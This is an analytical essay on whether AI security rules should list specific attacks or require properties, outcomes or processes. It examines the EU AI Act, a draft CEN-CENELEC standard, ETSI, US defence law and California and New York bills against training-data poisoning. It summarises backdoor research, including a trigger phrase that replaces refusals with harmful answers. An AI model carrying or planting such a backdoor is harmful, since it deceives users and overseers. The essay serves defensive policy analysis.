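# Should AI safety rules name specific attacks or state the properties a system must keep?

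## The training pipeline and the ways to write a rule that protects it

Developers train a modern AI system by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model produces useful text, images or decisions. The training data determine most of what the model learns, so anyone who can change the data or the weights can change how the finished system behaves. Governments, standards bodies and security agencies have begun to write rules against such tampering. Some rules name the attacks that a developer must guard against. Others state properties the system must keep whatever an attacker tries, and most real rules do both. Comparing these approaches requires knowing where an attacker can get in, what each kind of rule demands, and what it would mean for a rule to keep pace with research or for an inspector to verify compliance.

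### From raw data to a finished model

The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a finished model. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, its stages are collecting and filtering data, pre-training, fine-tuning, feedback training, evaluation and storing the weights. An outsider has no dealings with the developer and can reach the pipeline only through the public web or services open to everyone. A supplier provides data, software or ready-made models. An insider works for the developer and has access to its systems.

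Most of the raw text comes from the web, in amounts nobody could read. A model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An outsider can publish pages and hope the developer collects them. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can put new content there. The supplier of a curated dataset can include malicious examples, knowingly or not. Once the files have arrived, an insider can alter them or loosen the filter meant to catch bad ones.

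In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across all this text. Outsiders have no new point of entry at this stage, so they depend on the pages they have already placed. Suppliers can get in through the third-party software libraries that training code relies on, and insiders can change the code directly. Pre-training produces a base model. Many companies skip this stage and use another firm's base model, in which case the entire model comes from a supplier.

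Fine-tuning trains the base model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often requests paired with good answers. Developers commonly gather these from outside contractors, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility that attackers infiltrate the contractors. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. An attacker may slip examples into the training data, edit the weights, distribute a tampered adapter (a small file of extra weights that people attach to a model), or upload data through a commercial fine-tuning service. Any customer of such a service has the last kind of access, but other attacks on the stages after pre-training assume access that an ordinary web user lacks, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) emphasises.

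Feedback training comes next. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Commonly, a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the main model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Developers often obtain both the fine-tuning examples and the comparisons from third parties and cannot always confirm their integrity, as Sanderson, Wang and colleagues note in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). A dishonest rater can mark the worse answer as better, and so can an outsider if the developer reuses ratings from ordinary users. An insider can also tamper with the reward model.

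Tampering with an evaluation changes what the developer believes about the model without changing the model itself. Test data also have suppliers, and *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), a memo from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, lists test data alongside training data and weights as parts of the supply chain. Whoever writes the test can omit questions that would expose a fault, and an outsider who learns the questions can design an attack that they won't detect. An insider can also edit the results.

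The finished weights are stored in one or more files. An insider with write access, an outsider who breaks in, or a cloud company that stores the files can replace them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can alter a copy and offer it for download, becoming a supplier to any developer who uses it.

### Techniques, classes and threat models

An attack technique is one particular way of attacking, usually described in a single paper. An attack class is a family of techniques that tamper with the same thing. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model or pre-trained component that someone then uses to build another system. Techniques in the same class can work very differently. Vassilev and colleagues' examples of model poisoning include TrojNN, which works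 out a trigger from a trained network and then retrains the network to respond to it. They also include Dropout Attack, which manipulates the randomness in training so that the model does badly on chosen categories.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Sanderson and colleagues built theirs from requests that a model should refuse, adding the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to some of them and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The attacker hopes for a model that refuses as usual until someone types the phrase. Li and colleagues describe other triggers, including a theme, a long template and a cue in another language. They also distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, a general shift in what a model will refuse that needs no trigger.

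These terms overlap. Data poisoning and model poisoning are ways to attack a system, and a backdoor is one possible result of either. A rule that lists both "data poisoning" and "backdoors" therefore names one by its method and the other by its effect.

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can access or change, what they know and what they want. Their knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the system, to "black-box", where they can do little more than send queries. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

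In the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the threat model changes but the technique is always label flipping, in which an attacker swaps the right answer for a wrong one. In one version, a single attacker poisons several stages using one trigger. In another, separate attackers work at separate stages, and none of them knows the others' data, budgets or aims. Each can corrupt a fixed share of the examples at one stage. One of the settings for fine-tuning is 2%, or 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse. Each attacker wants harmful answers when their own trigger appears and ordinary behaviour the rest of the time. If a rule named label flipping but didn't specify the threat model, a developer would not know whether to prepare for one attacker or several.

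### One duty in four forms

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 20,000 question-and-answer pairs from a contractor so that it can answer patients' questions for a clinic. A regulator wants the company to protect that dataset and can write the rule in four ways.

An enumerated requirement names the attacks a developer must protect against: *the developer shall protect the dataset against label flipping and against the insertion of trigger phrases.* The developer knows what to work on, and an inspector can check compliance item by item. If the list is exhaustive, the developer has no duty to protect against attacks that aren't on it.

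A property requirement makes the company responsible for keeping something true, whichever attack anyone tries: *the model shall not acquire from the dataset any behaviour that an unauthorised person planted there.* How much the rule protects depends on which property the drafter picks. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies ask organisations to ensure that data "has not been tampered with at any point" in the system's life. A drafter could choose a narrower property, such as the dataset being identical to the one the contractor signed. The company could then comply by comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change when the file changes. But it could still comply while training on poison that somebody wrote into the answers before the contractor signed the dataset.

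An outcome requirement sets a measured result, with a metric and a threshold. The attack success rate that Sanderson and colleagues use would serve as the metric:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{eval}}}\big[\pi(T(x)) \in B\big]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from a test set, *T* adds the trigger, π gives the finished model's response, and *B* is the set of forbidden responses. The rate is the share of triggered requests that produce a forbidden response. The clause might read: *the attack success rate shall be below 1% on 1,000 test requests.* An inspector cannot apply *T* if only the attacker knows the trigger. The inspector could instead poison a copy of the dataset with triggers of their own choosing, run the company's defences and training on it, and measure how often the triggers still work. But testing the rule this way requires a list of attacks, even though the rule's wording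 names none.

A process requirement obliges the company to carry out and document certain steps: *the developer shall write a threat model for the dataset, record who supplied each example, and review both every six months.* Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. A typical step is threat modelling, which ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from a European standards body, defines as a process for identifying and addressing potential security threats during design and development. The company complies by taking the required steps, even if the dataset still ends up poisoned. A clause that prescribes a particular control, such as hashing every file on arrival, is therefore also a process requirement.

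Rules in force usually both name specific attacks and state properties a system must keep. The EU's AI Act, for example, combines a general duty of resilience with a non-exhaustive list of attacks, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Lists of attacks can be closed or open, and their entries can be techniques or classes. A closed list covers only what it names, while an open list gives examples, usually after words like "such as" or "including". A closed list of techniques is the narrowest kind. If it names TrojNN and Dropout Attack, it does not cover a third method of model poisoning that someone publishes a week later. A closed list with the single entry "model poisoning" covers the new method, but not an attack on the data. An open list can extend to both, but an inspector who meets an unnamed attack needs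 some reason to count it in or out. That reason will usually be a property the drafter had in mind, whether or not it appears in the text. An open list of classes is therefore close to a property requirement, and a comparison that treats all lists alike would obscure this similarity.

### Three senses of keeping pace

People who say that a rule keeps pace with attack research may mean that its wording still covers a newly discovered attack, that the controls it prescribes still work against that attack, or that the test for compliance still detects a failure. The test and the requirement can become outdated at different times, and they are sometimes in different documents. ETSI, for example, has a separate specification for assessing conformity with its standard.

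The clinic's dataset shows how a rule's wording can cover an attack that its required check and test fail to catch. Suppose the rule names data poisoning, prescribes a hash check on delivery, and requires a test of whether the company's filter can find ten known trigger phrases planted in a copy of the data. An attacker takes a job with the contractor and writes poisoned answers whose trigger is any question about one particular drug, rather than a set phrase. The rule clearly covers this attack, because it is data poisoning. But the hash check finds nothing wrong, since the file arrived exactly as the contractor sent it, and the company passes the test because its filter is good at finding phrases.

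An attacker could corrupt the software that supplies random numbers to the training run. This would leave the dataset untouched, so a rule that names only "data poisoning" would not cover it, but a routine test of the model's accuracy in each category might reveal the damage.

Controls also differ in where they act in the pipeline. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning by stage. Data-level defences inspect, filter or rewrite the data before training, others limit the harm during training, and others look for signs of poisoning in the finished model. A rule that prescribes only data-level defences requires no later safeguard if a new attack gets past them, however broadly the duty is worded.

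### Four ways of verifying

An inspector can check whether the company has complied by reading documents, running tests, auditing the model or asking for a proof. The NSA guidance includes a similar range of checks over a system's life, from audits and model testing to formal verification "when appropriate and possible".

The natural way to check a process requirement is to inspect the company's documents, including its threat model, supplier records and access logs. If the records are accurate, this can settle whether the company did what it promised, but it gives only indirect evidence about the model.

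A test shows how a system behaves on chosen inputs, and how far that result applies to other inputs depends on what the tester knows about the system. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) contrasts AI testing with car safety. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a theory of what determines the damage. Nobody has a comparable theory that justifies expecting a model that behaves well on tested requests to behave well on untested ones. For example, a model with a backdoor can behave correctly on every tested request if none contains the trigger.

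An auditor who can see the model's weights, training data and code, as well as its inputs and outputs, can search the 20,000 pairs for odd examples or look inside the model for traces of a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues mention proposals to find such traces with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network.

A theorem might guarantee that the model's answer to a given question stays the same if an attacker changes at most *k* of the 20,000 pairs. This guarantee would hold for every attack within the limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. But *k* is an assumption about the attacker. No proof about the model can establish how many pairs the contractor's staff actually changed, so the inspector has to go back to the records to find out.

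## What current AI rules and standards say

A few words can change how strictly a rule binds a company. In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. In a law that lists attacks, "where appropriate" lets a company argue that one of them does not apply to it.

### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets many requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring, university admissions or medical devices. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market is its "provider". Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its fifth paragraph covers deliberate attacks. That paragraph has three sentences, which give a general duty, a qualification and a list of attacks, in the official online text, the European Commission's *Article 15*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this paragraph,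 as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* shows.

Under the general duty, high-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" that exploit weaknesses in the system. This requirement states a property the system must keep and gives part of a threat model, in which the attacker is an unauthorised third party who wants to change what the system does. It does not specify the attacker's knowledge or resources, so a company building a credit-scoring system cannot tell whether to prepare for a lone fraudster or a foreign intelligence service.

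It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" covers insiders and suppliers. An engineer who edits the weights works for the provider, so is hard to describe as a third party. A contractor's employee who writes poisoned answers is a third party, but has permission to write answers. Under this wording, a regulator could reasonably argue that nobody authorised the poisoned answers, and the company could reasonably argue that the contract authorised the employee's access.

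Technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues read this as accepting that complex models cannot resist every attack, since nobody can anticipate all types of attack and attackers adapt to defences. They also note that the preceding paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against accidental errors and faults, while this one requires them only to be "resilient" against attackers. They suggest that the EU set the lower standard for attacks because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes.

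The paragraph on accidents also calls for technical and organisational measures, while the one on attacks mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether providers must still take organisational measures against attacks. This is a gap for the training pipeline, because much of the protection against dishonest staff and suppliers is organisational, such as dividing permissions between people, vetting contractors, and writing audit rights into contracts.

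The list of attacks comes last. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to make the model err), confidentiality attacks (which extract private data or the model itself) and "model flaws". All of these are classes of attack except "model flaws", which is unclear.

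The word "include" leaves the list open, and Nolte and colleagues read this as covering both the attacks and the parts of the system that an attacker may exploit. "Where appropriate" lets a provider omit items that don't apply to its system. For example, a provider that trains its model from scratch has no pre-trained components to protect and can leave out model poisoning. Nolte and colleagues infer that a provider must at least assess the training data, the pre-trained components, the model and its inputs one by one.

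The named attacks and the Act's general duty only partly overlap. Someone who copies a model or extracts patient records from it does not alter its use, outputs or performance, so the general duty does not obviously cover that theft, but the entry on confidentiality attacks does. The Act limits model poisoning to "pre-trained components used in training". Finished weights in storage are not such a component, so a provider's obligation to guard against an intruder swapping them has to come from the general duty.

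"Model flaws" is the weakest entry in the list. Nolte and colleagues call it a vague legal term with no established counterpart in machine learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programming mistake, whereas the attacks listed before this entry exploit the normal behaviour of a model that works properly. Nolte and colleagues propose to read the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an "AI-specific" vulnerability. Their test is a thought experiment in which the AI model is replaced with a program that follows rules written by people. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific.

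The thought experiment produces sensible results for the clinic's chatbot. Poisoned question-and-answer pairs are an AI-specific problem because a program with handwritten rules would not learn from them. A stolen server password is not AI-specific, since the thief could tamper with either kind of program. The proposal gives an inspector a reason to include or exclude an attack that the Act doesn't name, which the Act does not provide. But this is a proposal by three scholars, and a court or standards body could choose a different test.

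### How much protection the Act requires

Article 8(1) partly sets the level of protection, which neither the general duty nor the list specifies. It requires providers to take account of a system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI, according to the European Commission's *Article 8*. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, treats this as a principle for interpreting the requirements that follow it.

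Article 15 can therefore require more over time without being amended. If providers generally come to accept a new method for finding planted examples in fine-tuning data, a company that ignores it may no longer comply. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must regularly reassess and update the appropriate level of robustness, and the articles behind this conclusion also apply to cybersecurity.

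The level of protection required under Article 8(1) will trail behind research, because a defence that one laboratory published last month is hardly "generally acknowledged". The level also depends on what defenders can do rather than what attackers can do. If an attack has no accepted defence, an inspector can demand little under Article 8(1) beyond evidence that the provider considered the problem.

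Article 9, on risk management, contains part of an outcome requirement. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but they choose the metrics and thresholds themselves. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that they tested. A buyer can compare the stated level with the test results, but the Act does not specify what level the system should have reached.

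In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the Act's robustness provisions. They find that the provisions lack parameters, metrics and acceptability thresholds, and argue that "robust" has no testable meaning until someone specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For the clinic's chatbot, "of what" might be the share of correct answers about drug doses, and "to what" might be misspelt questions or planted triggers. Specifying "to what" amounts to writing a list, as with the clinic's attack success rate.

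Two other articles protect the pipeline by requiring providers to follow certain processes, and neither mentions an attack. Article 10 requires providers to have data governance practices that cover how they collected their data and where it came from, and Article 9 requires them to identify "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) classifies the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act. It splits the articles into single obligations, using "shall" and "must" as markers, and removes statements that impose nothing on a provider or user. Four raters classed 40 of the remaining 87 requirements (46%) as duties to run a process, 20 (23%) as duties to produce documents and 27 (31%) as directly addressing risks specific to AI. All 18 requirements in Article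 9 were process duties, while six of the eight in Article 15 addressed AI-specific risks.

These figures don't measure how often the Act uses lists or properties, because the AI-specific group contains both. The raters also came from one institution and agreed least about that group (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). But reclassifying some borderline clauses would be unlikely to reverse a majority of 60 to 27. Under these articles, an inspector can mostly check whether the provider followed a process or wrote a document. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the Act deliberately leaves providers to identify specific risks, and that the risks it names are only a minimum.

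### The draft standard prEN 18282

The EU expects technical standards to supply the missing detail. A standard becomes a harmonised standard if the European Commission accepts it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the law. The candidate for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, circulated for comment in May 2026. It is still a draft, and its wording may change.

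Clause 10 of the draft expands the Act's list into 25 subclauses, one for each combination of five problems and five duties. The problems are data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The duties are to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each problem. Another subclause covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, and does not follow the five-part pattern.

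The duties apply at different times. The draft defines detection as identifying actual or attempted attacks during training, deployment or operation. Control means limiting the consequences over time, for instance by stopping an attack from spreading or recurring. For the clinic, prevention might mean vetting the contractor, and detection might mean searching the 20,000 pairs for anomalies. Control might mean requiring a pharmacist's approval before the chatbot gives dosage advice, which is the only one of the three measures that would still help if the other two failed.

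Under the clauses around the grid, a provider works through processes for identifying vulnerabilities and threats before choosing measures. Clause 5.3 is headed "Required outcomes", clause 11.4 covers "Poisoning resistance testing" and clause 11.9 covers "Acceptance criteria". According to the scope statement, the document is also to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The document therefore combines a list of attack classes, a set of processes and the framework of an outcome requirement, all intended to support the property in Article 15(5).

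The testing clauses cover adversarial testing in more detail than poisoning resistance testing. Adversarial testing has separate headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Poisoning resistance testing has a single heading and takes up less than a page. The difficulty of a poisoning test depends on how many examples the imagined attacker may change and whether they know the defence. Unless the final standard settles those points, two companies could pass tests of very different difficulty and report the same result.

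In Article 15(5) of the Act, data poisoning means manipulating the training data set. The draft's definition extends to poisoning data "used during inference or retrieval processes", which covers a false document that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. The draft also defines fine-tuning data as a subset of training data, so poisoned pairs from the clinic's contractor clearly count as poisoned training data.

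The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. The Act describes them as inputs designed to cause a mistake, but the draft requires a "small perturbation" of a typical input. The draft's definition of model evasion is broad, covering any attack that can alter correct behaviour on particular inputs or classes of inputs. Read literally, this includes backdoors, even those planted during training. A provider could therefore classify the same backdoor as data poisoning, model poisoning or model evasion, and each category brings a different set of measures.

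The draft's third guiding principle allows a provider to use alternatives where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", provided that it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The fourth is that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, which partly fills the gap that Nolte and colleagues found. But it leaves the conventional security of servers and networks to other standards, so an inspector investigating a theft of stored weights would have to consult those as well as the draft.

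This list may be open or closed, depending on how people use the standard. The grid has a fixed set of rows, but the required threat identification could reveal an attack that fits none of them. The presumption of compliance gives companies a strong reason to concentrate on what the standard spells out. If inspectors do the same and treat threat identification as a formality, the Act's open list could become closed in practice.

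### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, covers all AI systems except those built purely for academic research. It follows the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary and was meant to help create such a standard. The ETSI standard sets out 13 principles, each divided into numbered provisions. Three of these provisions approach the same threat in different ways.

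ETSI's Provision 5.1.2-2 is a property requirement. It says developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures, but it gives no metric. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model through specially crafted inputs, and classes data poisoning as one type. Editing a model's stored weights involves no crafted input, so the provision may not cover it, despite its broad wording. Another provision, on securing models, data and training pipelines through access control, probably does.

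Provision 5.1.3-1 requires a process and names specific attacks only as examples. Developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and manage the risks, and their threat modelling "should" address attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". (Model inversion recovers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference determines whether a particular record was in that data.) Because the attacks come under "should", a developer whose threat model omits data poisoning has ignored a recommendation but has not clearly broken a requirement. When system operators choose controls for the risks they find, they may also weigh the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance".

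ETSI's provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. Sub-provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI reasons that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. When someone reports a poisoned page, a developer with good records can find out whether the poisoned version was in the model's training data.

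An inspector can check such records by picking a hundred documents from the dataset and asking for the address and date of each. Provision 5.1.2-2 is much closer to what the public cares about, but two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a system "withstands" attack. ETSI made this hard-to-check property binding but only recommended the easily checked minimum record. Some of the standard's other provisions are both binding and easy to check, including a duty to release cryptographic hashes for any model components that a developer shares with others.

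### Two sections of the US defence act

The United States has put comparable language into a law about its own armed forces. Congress instructs the Secretary of Defense to write a cybersecurity policy for the AI that the department uses in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. The section binds the department, so its clauses determine what the policy must address rather than what a developer must do.

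Clause (b)(1) calls for protection against threats specific to AI, "including" model serialization attacks (which hide malicious code in a saved model file), model tampering, data leakage, adversarial prompt injection (instructions slipped into the text a model reads), model extraction, model jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. The list mixes results, such as data leakage, with routes into the system, such as supply chain attacks, and ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, such as jailbreaks.

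Data poisoning is not among the seven entries. A lawyer might fit it under supply chain attacks if a supplier provided the bad data, or under model tampering because poisoned data changes the model. Neither entry fits well when an outsider publishes poisoned web pages and waits for a developer to collect them. The list is open, so the omission does not excuse the department from addressing poisoning, but an official who used the list as a checklist would miss it.

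Clause (b)(4) requires the policy to address standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring that ensure the "integrity and resilience" of AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Poisoned training data corrupts a system on any ordinary reading, so this property covers the attack that the list leaves out. But the clause states the property only as the purpose of the standards, so the department could satisfy it by writing standards aimed at integrity and still end up with a corrupted system.

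*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework and then change the procurement rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department have to follow it. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, including a non-exhaustive list of risks. The list starts with insider threats and also names supply chain risks (including data poisoning and counterfeit parts), adversarial tampering and theft. It therefore clearly covers dishonest employees, whereas the EU's phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves that in doubt.

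Section 1513 also defines the technology that needs protecting, which includes source code, model weights, training methods, the data used in development and the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness. Unlike a list of attacks, a list of assets can require the contractor to protect the evaluation software, for example, without predicting how anyone might tamper with it. CEN-CENELEC's draft similarly has a binding annex on AI-specific assets.

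Congress said the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computer systems used in areas such as intelligence and military command. The implementation plan must also include metrics for progress and effectiveness, which Congress left the department to choose. The Secretary has to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. Contractors could eventually face a list, an outcome requirement or a set of prescribed controls, depending on how the department writes the procurement rules.

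### Rules for the most capable models

Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models concentrate on theft and catastrophic misuse. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, mentions threats such as model theft, unauthorised releases and cyberattacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that "cyberattacks" includes the attacks in Article 15(5), such as data poisoning.

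Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive prevention and cybersecurity measures. The code's commitments, which the Future of Life Institute presents online in its *Code of Practice Explorer*, show what kind of attack those security measures are for.

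Commitment 6 requires adequate protection for models and their physical infrastructure throughout the life cycle, so that risks arising from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable. This resembles a property requirement, but it is limited to a closed list of things that can happen to the model, however an attacker brings them about. The list covers an intruder who breaks in to alter the weights, because that is unauthorised access, but not an outsider who plants poisoned data on public web pages that the developer willingly collects and trains on.

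The exemption from this commitment also reflects a concern with theft. A developer does not have to take the security measures if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one, but less sense for tampering, because a poisoned model can harm the people who rely on it regardless of how it compares with other models.

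Poisoning may still fall under the code's general process for managing systemic risk. Signatories identify and analyse these risks, decide which are acceptable by setting criteria, and apply suitable safeguards throughout the life cycle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models against foreseeable harms. Developers could use the process to find poisoning risks that Commitment 6 leaves out, provided they think to look for them and class them as systemic.

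Frameworks written for this kind of regime also combine general goals with specific measures. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), hosted on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR, sets a general goal by calling for security measures designed to protect against threat actors. It then lists particular controls that an inspector can confirm, such as encrypting unreleased weights.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. In the bill's findings, the legislature stated its intention "to create more transparency" (*California SB 53*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the topics include risk assessments, the use of third-party assessors, responses to safety incidents, and cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer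 by internal or external parties". Developers must also update their frameworks at least once a year, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

This process requirement includes a property, which is that nobody, expressly including insiders, modifies or transfers the weights without permission. But the developer's duty is to describe its practices, and the description can be accurate even if the practices are weak. The property also does not cover poisoned data. When a developer trains on planted examples, its own authorised training run changes the weights, so no unauthorised modification occurs in the usual sense.

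New York's RAISE Act, as the bill stood in November 2025, was more demanding than SB 53. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which compares the two, the New York bill required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The bar on dangerous releases is a property requirement, while the protocols are a process requirement. Neither depends on a list of attacks. Like "the state of the art" in the EU's Article 8(1), "reasonable" can change in meaning as practice changes, but a company may not know exactly what it means until a regulator or court decides.

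Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favours the New York approach because it gives people some recourse against a company that fails to protect them. The group wants a federal law to let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. That would resemble the European arrangement, in which legislators state a general duty and a more technical body sets the details.

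### Mixed forms

Each of these rules combines at least two of the four forms, and none relies on a closed list of attack techniques. Where a rule names attacks, it usually names classes and leaves the list open. The main exception, in the EU code, is a closed list of things that might happen to a model. The statutory texts of Article 15 and sections 1512 and 1513 set no numerical threshold that a system must meet. They leave the choice of metric to providers, standards bodies or the Department of Defense.

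| Rule | Form | Open or closed list |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5), general duty | Property | No list |
| AI Act, Article 15(5), named attacks | Enumerated, "where appropriate" | Open, mostly attack classes |
| AI Act, Article 9, testing | Outcome, with metric and threshold chosen by the provider | No list |
| CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282, clause 10 | Enumerated, with five duties for each class | Fixed headings, beside a duty to identify threats |
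| CEN-CENELEC draft prEN 18282, clauses 5.3, 11.4 and 11.9 | Outcome and testing | No list in the headings |
| ETSI, provision 5.1.2-2 | Property | Closed: attacks, unexpected inputs, failures |
| ETSI, provision 5.1.3-1 | Process | Open, in a recommendation |
| ETSI, provision 5.2.4-2.1 | Process, recommended | No list of attacks |
| US defence act, section 1512(b)(1) | Enumerated | Open, seven threats |
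| US defence act, section 1512(b)(4) | Process with a property as its purpose | No list |
| US defence act, section 1513 | Process, with a level of protection set by comparison | Open, includes data poisoning |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 6 | Property, within a wider process | Closed, three routes to harm |
| California, SB 53 | Process (disclosure), with a property for weights | No list of attacks |
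| New York, RAISE Act (bill as of November 2025) | Property and process, judged by reasonableness | No list of attacks |

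## What the theory of regulation predicts

Scholars have studied the choice between detailed and general rules in fields such as food safety, chemicals and pollution. They find that the better choice depends on how often the same situation recurs, whether inspectors can measure results, how similar the regulated companies are, and who knows most about the risk.

### The cost of deciding in advance

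Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes two kinds of law by when somebody decides what they require. Lawmakers settle the content of a "rule" before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A "standard", such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its exact content afterwards, when an official or judge assesses what a driver did. (Standards in this sense have nothing to do with technical standards such as ETSI's.)

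Rules usually take more effort to write than standards, because the drafter has to work out the right answer in advance. They usually take less effort to apply, because under a standard people have to guess what a judge will decide and the judge then has to investigate. Lawmakers draft a law only once, but people and judges have to apply it in every case, so a rule saves effort overall when the same situation recurs often.

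An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to attacks. Suppose that 100 times a year, a company has to decide how to deal with an attack and an inspector has to judge that decision. A closed list of ten known techniques costs €500,000 to research and write, and a general property requirement costs €50,000. Each case costs €5,000 if the technique is on the list. Under the property requirement each case costs €25,000, because both sides need experts to work out what the property demands. If the list omits an attack, nobody defends against it and the average damage is €50,000. Assume for now that all other defences work. If *p* is the share of cases involving unlisted attacks, the yearly costs in thousands of euros are:

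$$C_{\text{list}} = 500 + 100\,[5(1-p) + 50p] = 1000 + 4500p$$

$$C_{\text{property}} = 50 + 100 \times 25 = 2550$$

Listing specific attacks costs less than requiring properties when under about 34% of cases involve unlisted attacks, and more when the share is higher. At 10%, the list costs €1.45 million and the property requirement €2.55 million. At 60%, the list costs €3.7 million.

The result also depends on the number of cases. With only ten cases a year, the list costs more even if it names every attack, because too few companies use it to justify the cost of drafting it. If companies under the property requirement fail to stop half of the unlisted attacks, perhaps because they can't work out how to meet the requirement, the break-even share rises from 34% to 78%.

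A drafter can also combine the two, using the list for familiar cases and the property for the rest. Under the original assumptions this costs 1,050 + 2,000*p*, which is less than the property requirement alone if fewer than three quarters of cases involve unlisted attacks. Article 15(5) of the AI Act has roughly this structure, although it does not prescribe a defence for each attack.

Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. The Act's general duty of resilience is a standard in Kaplow's sense, but a harmonised standard such as prEN 18282 would specify much of what the duty requires before any dispute arose. Standards bodies would do most of the drafting work instead of the legislature.

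### Fair notice

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that a company that implements a prescribed design can be confident that it complies. Under a general duty, the company may learn what the law required only when it receives a penalty.

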